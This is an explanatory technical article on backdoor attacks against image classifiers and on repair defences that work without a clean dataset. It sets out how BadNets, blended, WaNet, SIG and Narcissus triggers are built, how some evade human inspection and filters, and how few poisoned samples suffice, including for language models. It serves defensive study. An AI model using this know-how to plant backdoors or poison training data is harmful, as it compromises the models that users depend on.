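# Backdoor attacks on deep neural networks and lightweight defences that need no clean reference dataset

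## Backdoors and the terms needed to follow the defences

A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is hidden behaviour in a trained neural network that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works normally. An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering a small part of the network's training data, so anyone who trains on images from strangers or downloads a trained model may have a backdoored network without knowing it.

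The standard example concerns road signs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, started from 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added copies of some photographs with a yellow square on the sign, roughly the size of a Post-it note, and labelled the stop signs among these copies as speed limits. A network trained on the mixture classified 89.3% of ordinary signs correctly, against 90.0% for a network trained on the untouched photographs. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits. The three researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network's output was "speed limit", with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

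Researchers are still working on physical triggers of this kind. *DETOUR* (2026) uses an ordinary mug as the trigger for an object detector, a network that locates and names the objects in a picture.

### How an image classifier arrives at a class

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and computes one probability for each class through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In most image networks this function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation. ReLU has no upper limit, so an activation can become very large.

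All the layers before the last form the feature extractor, which turns the picture into a vector of numbers, its features. The last layer computes one weighted sum of the features for each class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For a single image, the cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the image's label. This loss is close to zero when the network confidently predicts the label and large when it confidently predicts another class.

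For example, suppose the feature extractor outputs only two features, A and B. A is large for red octagons, and B is zero unless the picture contains a yellow square.

| | Stop | Speed limit | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weight on A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Last-layer weight on B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Logits for a plain stop sign (A = 2, B = 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
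| Logits with the yellow square (A = 2, B = 3) | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 1.8% | 98.1% | 0.1% |

The plain stop sign, correctly labelled, has a loss of −ln 0.844 = 0.17. The stop sign with the yellow square has the attacker's label, "speed limit", and a loss of 0.02. Without feature B its loss would be 2.17, so training on mislabelled pictures favours a feature like B. The margin of a class is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. The yellow square moves the margin of "speed limit" from −2 to +4 without changing the evidence for "stop".

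Feature B is a simplified example, but a fairly realistic one. In one of their road-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of units in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the yellow square was in the picture.

### Measuring an attack

The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs, here "speed limit". The poison rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered, so 2,500 altered images in a training set of 50,000 give a poison rate of 5%. The victim model is the model trained on the poisoned data, before any attempt to repair it.

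The road-sign attack is a dirty-label attack because the attackers changed the labels of the poisoned examples. In a clean-label attack the labels stay correct, so a person checking the data would find no stop signs labelled as speed limits. But clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

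Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test inputs that a backdoored model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the target class. The attacker wants both to be high, and the defender wants a high ACC with a low ASR.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines ASR as the probability that a test image carrying the trigger is classified as the target class, and its formula draws from the whole test set. Taken literally, this counts a correctly classified image from the target class as a successful attack. With ten classes of equal size, a flawless network with no backdoor would then have an ASR of 10%. For an ASR of zero to mean "no effect", evaluators have to exclude images that belong to the target class.

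A low ASR also does not mean that the model has recovered. If a repaired network classifies the stop sign with the yellow square as "warning", the attack has failed by definition, but the car still does not stop. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most one. The remainder is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to neither the target class nor the true class, and in the benchmark this share tended to be larger on datasets with more classes.

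### Why ordinary test accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

In a variant of the road-sign attack, Gu and colleagues trained a network to put any sign with a yellow square into a randomly chosen wrong class. They measured the average accuracy of this network and of an honestly trained one, on signs with and without the square:

| | Signs without the square | Signs with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained network | 90.0% | 82.0% |
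| Backdoored network | 86.4% | 1.3% |

A buyer who tests the backdoored network on ordinary photographs gets only one figure from this table, the 86.4%. A sound network trained slightly less well could plausibly score the same, and the buyer has no clean version to compare it with. The right-hand column would reveal the backdoor immediately, but the buyer cannot fill it in without knowing the trigger. The attacker only needs the network to reach the accuracy the buyer requires.

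The difference in the left-hand column can be much smaller than this. On handwritten digits, the same researchers tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another, and the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network without a backdoor.

Per-class accuracy can reveal problems that the average hides. When the trigger was a small picture of a bomb, the backdoored network's accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the clean network, while average accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%. A careful tester might have been suspicious of the speed-limit result, but a class can have low accuracy for many reasons unrelated to a backdoor, and the figure alone can't prove there is one without a clean network for comparison.

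### Adversarial examples and poisoning that lowers accuracy

A sticker on a stop sign can also fool a network that nobody has tampered with. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes black and white stickers that made a standard road-sign classifier return the attackers' chosen class in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. A sign altered this way is an adversarial example, an input changed so that a sound network gets it wrong. To make one, an attacker must compute a pattern that exploits weaknesses in a finished network. A backdoor attacker can instead choose any pattern, even an inconspicuous one, and have the network trained to respond to it. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. Training adds the backdoor to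 the weights, so a defender can hope to remove it while keeping the rest.

Cruder poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, aims to make a model useless. In one example from NIST, attackers added spam full of words from legitimate mail to a spam filter's training data, and the filter then produced more false alarms. Such poisoning degrades the model on all kinds of input, so routine accuracy monitoring usually exposes it, whereas a backdoor barely changes accuracy.

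### When the defender steps in, and with what

A defender can try to obtain a sound model by acting before, during or after training. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) adds two later stages, one for countering tampering with a deployed model's weights and one for screening individual inputs while the model is in use.

| Moment | What the defender does | What the defender may hold |
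|---|---|---|
| Before training | Looks for poisoned examples and removes or corrects them | The training data |
| During training | Changes the loss or the training procedure so that the backdoor does not take hold | The training data, the weights and full control of training |
| After training | Inspects the finished model and repairs or discards it | The weights, often a clean reference set, sometimes the training data; at worst, queries only |

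"Queries only" means the defender can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, like a customer of an online service. Such a defender can reject suspicious inputs but cannot change the model's weights.

Most research concerns the last row. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 published defences and classified nearly 60% as acting after training and 33% during it. They regret the imbalance because a defender who acts after training faces an attack that has already succeeded. Work on other kinds of model uses similar divisions. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) separates training-time from post-training defenders of language models, and *TimeGuard* (2026) sorts defences by stage before turning to time-series forecasting networks.

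A clean reference set is a small set of examples that the defender knows, from an outside source, to be unpoisoned. Abad and colleagues describe access to one as a standard assumption in the literature. More than 20 of the 32 defences in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues take clean examples as input. Only two, D-BR and EP, start from a backdoored model and its poisoned training data with no clean examples.

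A defender who acts after training is usually in nearly the opposite situation. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a user who has downloaded a classifier or inherited an old one. The training data are proprietary or long forgotten, but the user can collect a few clean examples of every class. The paper's method needs clean examples to repair the model, but not to detect a backdoor.

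In *PAD-FT*, a three-step repair method from Kyushu University, Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024) assume that the defender has the victim model's weights and the poisoned training data, but no clean reference set. From here on, "the defender" means someone in this position, unless a source assumes another. An example is a team that trained a classifier on a public dataset and later came to doubt the dataset. At a poison rate of 5%, 95% of the team's images are clean, but the team does not know which ones. A self-selected set is a set of examples that the defender picks out of the poisoned data as probably clean, without the outside guarantee that a clean reference set has.

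How often defenders really lack clean data is debatable. Anyone can photograph a few hundred road signs, but the assumption is more plausible when clean examples need expert labelling or come from equipment the defender does not own. Unlike the user of a downloaded model, the team can also retrain from scratch, so a repair is only worthwhile if it takes less computation than retraining.

Researchers who publish ACC and ASR figures have a clean test set for measuring accuracy, and they can put the trigger on test images because they planted the backdoor themselves. The defender has neither the clean test set nor the trigger.

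### The datasets and the network

CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images per class. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. It has shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Xu and colleagues use a variant, PreAct-ResNet18, in all their experiments.

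In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, PreAct-ResNet18 trained normally on clean data reached an accuracy of 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and 70.97% on CIFAR-100. A repaired model that scores 85% on CIFAR-10 has therefore lost noticeable accuracy, while one that scores 65% on CIFAR-100 is not far from normal. Both datasets are easy by current standards, and the field relies heavily on such data. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a far more demanding set of photographs in a thousand classes.

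## How poisoned training data implants a backdoor

The method used in the road-sign attack also works on other image classifiers. Gu and colleagues added the trigger to copies of some training images, relabelled the copies and trained the network on them together with the original images. The attack requires no change to the architecture or the loss, because the training algorithm processes a poisoned example like any other pair of image and label.

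An attacker free to redesign the network could add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the normal answer when it does. But a customer who had specified the architecture would notice the addition. Gu and colleagues therefore tested whether a network with an unchanged architecture could learn both to classify normal inputs and to respond to the trigger, starting with the handwritten digits of MNIST. Their trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. In one variant, the network was meant to label every digit with the trigger as the next digit up. It misclassified 0.48% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.50% for a network without a backdoor, and gave the attacker's answer for more than 99% of digits with the trigger.

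In *BadNets* the attacker also runs the training, and for some of the digit attacks the researchers had to change the step size or the number of images per step before training converged. Most work on defences assumes a weaker attacker who, as Wang and colleagues describe it, can insert examples but cannot see the rest of the data or the training process. A team that trained its own classifier on a public dataset has to worry about this weaker attacker.

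### Patches and blended patterns

Let x be the image as an array of pixel values and u the trigger pattern, an array of the same size. The mask m is 1 at the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. A patch trigger turns x into

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u

Outside the mask the image stays as it was, and inside it the pattern replaces the image completely, like a sticker.

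A blended trigger is a faint overlay. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed photographs of faces with a picture of Hello Kitty or with random noise:

x̃ = (1 − α)x + αu

The blend ratio α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, blending a pattern pixel of value 250 into an image pixel of value 100 gives 115, a change that is easy to overlook. The attacker can use a low ratio in the training images, which somebody may inspect, and a higher one when using the backdoor. Chen and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose with the ratio in the test images.

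Wang and colleagues give a formula that covers both kinds of trigger:

x̃ = (1 − αm) ⊙ x + αm ⊙ u

With α = 1 it produces the patch, and with a mask of ones everywhere it produces the full overlay.

### Counting the poisoned images in CIFAR-10

Gu and colleagues added triggered copies and kept the originals. Other researchers, including Nguyen and Tran (2021) in *WaNet*, replace the originals, so the dataset stays the same size. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. At a poison rate of 10%, the attacker alters 5,000 of the 50,000 images. If all of them come from the nine non-target classes, each of those classes loses about 556 images and keeps about 4,444. The target class grows to 10,000 images, half of them poisoned.

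| Poison rate | Poisoned images | Images labelled as the target class | Poisoned share of the target class | Images left in each other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5,500 | 9.1% | 4,944 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 7,500 | 33.3% | 4,722 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50.0% | 4,444 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 15,000 | 66.7% | 3,889 |

These numbers change slightly with the attacker's method. If the attacker adds 5,000 altered copies instead, the other classes keep all their images and the poison rate is 9.1%, but half of the target class is still poisoned. If the attacker draws from all ten classes, 500 of the altered images already belong to the target class, so that class ends up with 9,500 images, 53% of them poisoned.

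The share of poisoned images within the target class matters more to the defender than the overall poison rate. At an overall rate of 10%, half the images labelled as the target class are poisoned, while every image in the nine other classes is clean. A filter that keeps the majority of each class as clean cannot work on the target class at this rate because neither group is a majority, and at 20% it would keep the poisoned images.

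Counting labels would expose this attack on CIFAR-10, because the classes are known to be equal in size and the target class would be larger than the rest. In a dataset with naturally uneven classes, a large target class would not prove that the data had been poisoned.

### Why the network learns the trigger

Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss. For the cross-entropy, the gradient for the last-layer weight that connects a feature B to class k is

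(pₖ − yₖ) · B

where pₖ is the network's probability for class k, and yₖ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the others.

Suppose that feature B already responds to the yellow square on the stop sign but still has a weight of zero for every class. The network gives "speed limit" a probability of 11.4%, the attacker's label is "speed limit", and B has a value of 3. The gradient for the "speed limit" weight is (0.114 − 1) × 3 = −2.66, so training raises this weight. The gradient for the "stop" weight is 0.844 × 3 = 2.53, so training lowers it. With a step size of 0.1, and counting only the changes to B's weights, the margin of "speed limit" over "stop" rises from −2 to −0.44 after one such image and to +0.64 after a second, which changes the prediction to "speed limit".

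Ordinary images do not reverse this, because B is zero in them and so the gradient for its weights is zero. The poisoned stop signs also push the weights of feature A, the red octagon, towards "speed limit", but a much larger number of clean stop signs push them back.

Real networks also have to learn the feature itself, which the trigger makes easy. Photographs of aeroplanes show airliners and biplanes from every side, against sky or tarmac, so a network needs many features to recognise them all. The trigger patch has the same pixels in the same place in all 5,000 poisoned images. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, add that if two similar pictures of the same thing have different labels, only the trigger can account for the difference.

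Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in their digit networks responded specifically to the trigger. In their road-sign networks, they found such units only in later layers. They suspect that the network needed several layers to detect the sticker because it appeared at many sizes and angles. Learning such an easy shortcut also leaves other signs, such as a low training loss on the poisoned examples and unusually large activations and margins, which several defences look for.

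### What a human inspector would notice

In a dirty-label attack, an inspector can spot a poisoned image by its wrong label even if the trigger is invisible, since a cat labelled "aeroplane" looks wrong with or without a patch. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how reliably people do this. They gave 48 people from three data-labelling companies 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images each, of which 100 were poisoned. Across ten attacks that change both image and label, the inspectors missed 10.8% of the poisoned images.

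The inspectors did well, but at the same rate they would still miss about 540 of the 5,000 poisoned images in a full CIFAR-10 dataset. In the study, they also flagged about 9% of the clean images, so in a typical batch they raised nearly as many false alarms (roughly 82) as correct ones (roughly 89).

According to Abbasi and colleagues, automatic filters that look for unusual activations or features also work against many dirty-label and patch attacks.

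### Warping the image

Nguyen and Tran wanted a trigger that adds nothing to the picture. Their attack, WaNet, bends the image slightly, as if someone had printed it on rubber and pulled at it in several places. The attacker lays a coarse grid over the image, gives each grid point a small random shift, and interpolates between the points to obtain a smooth field M of shifts for all pixels. The poisoned image is

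x̃ = W(x, M)

where W moves the pixels according to M. The attacker draws M once and uses the same field for every image, so the trigger is the particular way in which the picture is bent.

The first networks that Nguyen and Tran trained this way learned to recognise small pixel-level traces left by the warping, which were simpler than the warp itself. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs possible triggers from a trained network, then exposed the backdoor. The researchers therefore added decoys, which were images warped by a different random field but correctly labelled. Of the training images, 10% had the attacker's warp and the target label, and 20% were decoys. The network now predicted the target class only in response to the exact field M. On CIFAR-10, it had a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an attack success rate of 99.55%, and it classified 93.55% of differently warped images correctly.

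To test whether people could spot the alterations, Nguyen and Tran showed 40 participants 25 original road-sign images mixed with 25 altered ones and asked which were genuine. The participants had learned beforehand how each attack works.

| Attack | Altered images that participants took for genuine |
|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% |
| Blended pattern | 1.4% |
| SIG (a wave pattern) | 2.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% |

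Guessing would give 50% in the WaNet test, so the warp was fairly close to invisible. Some participants noticed that a round sign was not quite round or that an edge was slightly curved. Participants also became suspicious of genuine images and rejected 17.4% of them.

However, the participants judged pictures without seeing the attacker's labels. WaNet changes labels, so a person checking the training data could spot that a warped cat was wrongly labelled "aeroplane" without noticing the warp.

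Filtering out the poisoned images is harder. Nguyen and Tran tested a filter that looks for them along the direction in which the network's features vary most, where poisoned examples from earlier attacks had formed a separate cluster. With 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped images, the two groups overlapped completely. A filter that could recognise warping would still have to distinguish the poisoned images from the decoys, which are also warped but have correct labels.

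Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who controls the whole training process and delivers a finished model. Someone who only contributes data could also submit warped images and decoys, but the attack might fail if the victim's training settings did not suit it.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

Barni and colleagues left the labels alone. Their attack, now usually called SIG, adds a weak signal to some images of the target class and to no others. For road signs the signal is a horizontal wave:

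v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf / m)

Here i is the row and j the column of a pixel, m is the width of the image, f is the number of waves across it and Δ is their height. The poisoned image, x + v, shows faint vertical stripes and has the correct label. After training, the attacker adds the same stripes to an image of another class. For handwritten digits, the researchers used a background that brightens gradually from left to right.

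Barni and colleagues call the stripes almost invisible, but participants in Nguyen and Tran's test, who knew what to look for, spotted them 97% of the time. An inspector who only checks whether pictures match their labels would still find nothing wrong. In the *META-SIFT* study, inspectors missed more than 86% of the poisoned images in attacks that changed only the picture. They would have missed about 90% if they had flagged a tenth of the images at random.

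This weakens the effect, as the gradient (pₖ − yₖ) · B shows. The relabelled stop sign has a large error, 0.114 − 1 = −0.886. If the attacker instead puts the trigger on a genuine speed-limit sign, which the network already recognises from its real features with a probability of 98%, the error is only −0.02. The push on the trigger's weight is then more than forty times weaker.

SIG must poison a large part of the target class to work. With the digit 4 as the target and equally strong signals in training and test, Barni and colleagues reached a success rate of 23% when they poisoned 20% of the class, and 67% when they poisoned 30%. Other digits were easier, but below 20% the attack weakened quickly. If too much of the class is poisoned, the network may rely on the signal and neglect the real features of the class. On CIFAR-10, the poison rate cannot exceed 10% of the training set, because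 at that rate all 5,000 images of the target class are altered and no clean example remains.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, traced the weakness to the choice of trigger. Stripes have nothing to do with speed limits, so the network has to learn the connection from scratch. They instead computed a pattern that already resembles the target class from the network's point of view:

δ* = arg min Σ L(f(x + δ), t)

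The sum runs over images x of the target class t, L is the loss, and f is a stand-in model that the attacker trains on public images of other classes and then on images of the target class. The formula picks the pattern δ that makes the model most confident that these images belong to class t, without changing any pixel by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. If the target class is "bird", the result is a pattern that the model strongly associates with birds. The attacker adds it to a few pictures of birds without changing their labels, and later adds an amplified version to pictures of other things.

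A person sees a slightly noisy photograph of a bird labelled "bird". Some filters can detect the trigger pattern because it contains a lot of fine-grained noise, which shows up in a frequency analysis. Researchers found that a smoother version of the pattern avoids this detection.

Filters that select typical images can do much worse than chance at finding clean images. In *META-SIFT*, one filter selected the 100 images of the target class closest to a reconstructed typical example. A random selection would have contained about 90 clean images, but the filter's selection contained none, presumably because the model treats an image with the pattern as more typical of its class.

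### How little poison is enough

In 2017, Gu and colleagues reported that their backdoor attack on a digit classifier still worked when only 10% of the training images contained the trigger, and other researchers soon succeeded with a much smaller share.

| Year and source | Attack and data | Labels | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Chen and colleagues | Sunglasses on faces | Changed | 57 of about 600,000 | Over 90% |
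| 2017, Chen and colleagues | Blended pattern on faces | Changed | 115 of about 600,000 | Over 80% |
| 2022, Zeng and colleagues | Patch, CIFAR-10 | Changed | 25 of 50,000 | 88.1% |
| 2022, Zeng and colleagues | Blended pattern, CIFAR-10 | Changed | 25 of 50,000 | 78.0% |
| 2022, Zeng and colleagues | Patch, CIFAR-10 | Correct | 25 of 50,000 | 2.6% |
| 2022, Zeng and colleagues | Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | Correct | 25 of 50,000 | 97.4% |
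| 2022, Zeng and colleagues | Narcissus, faces of public figures | Correct | 3 of 12,454 | 99.9% |

The two figures from Chen and colleagues are less extreme than they look. Their dataset covered 1,283 people, with an average of about 470 photographs each. If the target had that many, the 57 poisoned images made up roughly a tenth of the photographs with the target's label. The backdoor they implanted with five poisoned images responded only to slight variations of a single photograph.

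The CIFAR-10 figures allow a fairer comparison because the same researchers used the same number of images each time. Without relabelling, the success rate of the patch drops from 88.1% to 2.6%. Zeng and colleagues found that a trigger chosen without regard to the class works with correct labels only if about 70% of the target class is poisoned. Narcissus is an exception to the rule that clean-label attacks need more poisoned data. It also barely changed clean accuracy, which was 95.2% compared with 95.6% for a clean model.

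A number of poisoned images that works on one dataset can fail on another. The patch that succeeded with 25 relabelled images on CIFAR-10 had a success rate of only 0.4% with 50 relabelled images on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. The 50 images made up about 9% of their class and the 25 about 0.5%, so the poisoned share of a class does not determine success either. Narcissus reached 85.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, also with 50 images.

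If an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share of the data, a larger dataset offers no protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant, so the necessary share fell by a factor of about 43 from the smallest dataset to the largest. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

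They did not test image classifiers, or language models with more than 13 billion parameters. A language model learns to continue text from documents that have no class labels for an attacker to change, so the result may not apply to CIFAR-10. The image experiments by Zeng and colleagues do not show whether it does, because they changed the dataset while keeping the poison rate nearly fixed.

Even so, the CIFAR-10 figures suggest that filtering the data and training again may not remove the backdoor. A filter that finds 99% of 5,000 poisoned images leaves 50 behind, twice the number with which the relabelled patch reached a success rate of 88%.

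## What retraining and full fine-tuning cost, and what data they need

A team that distrusts its training data could filter the images and train a new model on the rest. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, using CIFAR-10 with 2,500 patched and relabelled images. One filter, of the kind that Nguyen and Tran had tested on warped images, discarded 7,500 images but missed 1,801 poisoned ones. The attack success rate after retraining was 100%. A filter based on clustering removed all 2,500 poisoned images along with 5,000 clean ones, and the retrained model's accuracy was 85.9%, compared with 94.9% without filtering. The clustering filter failed against WaNet, with an attack success rate of 99% after retraining.

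Other methods don't need an accurate filter, but Xu and colleagues consider them too demanding. They describe Huang and colleagues' method, DBD, as complex and slow to train. They object that neural attention distillation needs an extra model and clean data, and that full fine-tuning takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues give no run times for these methods or for PAD-FT.

These objections about computation, clean data and accuracy are separate. A method that needs very little computation may still require clean images that the defender doesn't have, while methods without that requirement can take hours to run. Either kind can also lower the model's accuracy.

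### DBD: training a new model without trusting the labels

DBD (decoupling-based backdoor defence) trains a new model on the poisoned data. The defender needs the whole training set and control of the training process, but not a clean reference set or a victim model.

In the first stage, the feature extractor learns from the images without their labels. Huang and colleagues use SimCLR, which makes two altered versions of each image by cropping, recolouring and blurring it. Training pushes the features of the two versions together and those of different images apart. Without labels, the network cannot learn that a yellow square means "speed limit", and the alterations often damage the trigger as well. Triggered images form their own cluster in a normally trained network, but after SimCLR a stop sign with a yellow square lies close to other stop signs.

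The second stage freezes the feature extractor and trains only the last layer, this time on all images with their labels. A relabelled stop sign looks like an ordinary labelling mistake and has a high loss. Huang and colleagues keep labels only for the half of the images with the lowest loss. At a poison rate of 5%, these 25,000 images included 8 poisoned images in the patch attack, 6 in the blended-pattern attack and 38 in the warping attack.

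The third stage trains the whole network again. The trusted half keeps its labels, and the other half uses the network's predictions as labels. After every epoch (one pass through the data), the method reselects the trusted half.

Under the patch attack, the model had 82.3% accuracy and a 5.1% attack success rate after two stages. The third stage raised accuracy to 92.4% and lowered the attack success rate to 1.0%. With features from ordinary supervised training instead of SimCLR, the attack success rate was 100%, so the method depends on the first stage.

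| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with DBD | Attack success rate with DBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94.9% | 92.4% | 1.0% |
| Blended | 94.1% | 92.2% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | 94.3% | 91.2% | 0.4% |

Huang and colleagues write that DBD lowers accuracy by less than two points against attacks that change labels, but in their own CIFAR-10 results accuracy drops by as much as 3.1 points. DBD did considerably worse when Xu and colleagues ran it for comparison with PAD-FT. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which also trains on poisoned data without a clean set, relies on how quickly the training loss of poisoned examples falls.

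### Plain full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning continues training the victim model on clean images, with every weight free to change. It needs no second model. Researchers usually assume that the defender has clean images equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a network with a blended backdoor in this way for 100 epochs in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023). Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.5%, and the attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. Most of the weights they examined had hardly changed.

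Fine-tuning on clean images barely changes the last-layer weights of a trigger feature, just as clean images barely changed them in the original training. The other weights also change little, however long fine-tuning lasts, because the victim model already classifies these images correctly and has few errors to learn from.

A higher learning rate, which makes each step larger, can move the model further from its starting point. Huang and colleagues tried three learning rates with 5% clean data:

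| Initial learning rate | Patch: accuracy | Patch: attack success rate | Blended: accuracy | Blended: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 94.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| 0.01 | 90.7% | 15.7% | 89.8% | 11.3% |
| 0.1 | 32.6% | 5.1% | 38.2% | 1.4% |

The researchers could pick 0.01 because they knew the trigger. A defender can measure only accuracy, and the most accurate model in this table still has its backdoor fully intact. Deliberately accepting a drop of a few points would be safer, but the accuracy figures don't show how large the drop has to be.

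### Neural attention distillation

*Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD; Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses a second network to guide the fine-tuning. NAD first copies the victim model and fine-tunes the copy, called the teacher, on the clean images for ten epochs. The original model, called the student, then trains on the same images for another ten epochs while NAD brings its internal responses closer to the teacher's.

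A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, one for each filter, with an activation at every position. NAD squares the activations at each position and adds them up across the grids:

A(i, j) = Σ_c F_c(i, j)²

The result is an attention map, which has high values where the layer responds strongly. In a network with a patch backdoor, the map of a triggered image peaks at the patch. The student's loss combines the usual cross-entropy with the distance between the two networks' maps:

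L = cross-entropy + β Σₗ ‖ A_T / ‖A_T‖ − A_S / ‖A_S‖ ‖

A_T and A_S are the teacher's and the student's maps, the sum runs over several depths in the network, and β sets how strongly the student has to imitate the teacher.

Although the teacher is not clean itself, NAD reduced the average attack success rate across six attacks to 7.2%, compared with 37.4% for plain fine-tuning, with about the same accuracy. Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning weakens the teacher's response to the trigger and that the summed maps pass on this weakening more effectively than individual activations would. In a test with the patch attack, the attack success rate was 98.4% after matching the raw activations and 3.8% after matching the maps. But a student that trains for too long starts to copy the teacher's remaining faults, so Li and colleagues recommend stopping after about five epochs, once accuracy no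 longer improves.

Xu and colleagues describe the teacher in NAD as a model trained beforehand on a clean dataset, but in the standard version it is only a copy of the student, briefly fine-tuned on the same clean images the student uses. The need for these images is a more serious objection. With 1% of the training set instead of 5%, the average attack success rate after NAD was 35.9%.

The defender must also choose β, which Li and colleagues set separately for each attack. They suggest raising it until accuracy falls below an acceptable level. This requires no knowledge of the trigger, but accuracy can fall sharply if β is raised too far. In tests by Huang and colleagues with WaNet, raising β from 1,000 to 2,500 reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 58.3%.

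### FT-SAM

Zhu and colleagues noticed that the units most closely involved in the backdoor tended to have large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, combines full fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique for finding weights at which the loss stays low even if they shift slightly.

For each batch of clean images, the algorithm computes the gradient g and shifts every weight in the direction that increases the loss:

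εᵢ = ρ wᵢ² gᵢ / √(Σⱼ wⱼ² gⱼ²)

Here wᵢ is the weight, gᵢ its gradient and ρ the size of the overall shift. A weight four times as large as another with the same gradient shifts sixteen times as far. The algorithm then computes a second gradient at the shifted weights and uses it to update the original weights. The shift disturbs the model's near-perfect fit to the clean images, so there are errors to learn from again, and Zhu and colleagues found larger gradients in the units related to the backdoor.

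Their comparison gave each method the same 5% of clean data:

| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | Victim model | Plain fine-tuning | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, patch | 93.8% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Attack success rate, blended | 97.7% | 82.2% | 55.0% | 4.9% |
| Attack success rate, WaNet | 98.9% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Attack success rate, average of ten attacks | 95.7% | 38.8% | 23.7% | 2.5% |
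| Accuracy, average of ten attacks | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.5% | 92.1% |

Plain fine-tuning is enough against the patch and warp attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't assume it is one of these. Average accuracy seems to rise after the repair only because two clean-label attacks had lowered the victim models' accuracy to about 84.5%. On the other eight attacks, FT-SAM lowered it by half a point.

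Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, measured a larger loss for FT-SAM, averaging 4.3 points across 14 attacks. They were promoting a rival method, NFT, which keeps the weights fixed and learns one multiplier per unit. The amount of clean data may also explain the difference, since they gave NFT only 1% of the training set.

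### Counting the computation

The computation these methods need can be measured in forward passes, each of which is a single image going through the network once. A training step takes about as much computation per image as three forward passes. After the forward pass, the algorithm works backwards through the layers and calculates two sets of gradients in each, one for the weights and one for the layer's inputs. Each set takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass.

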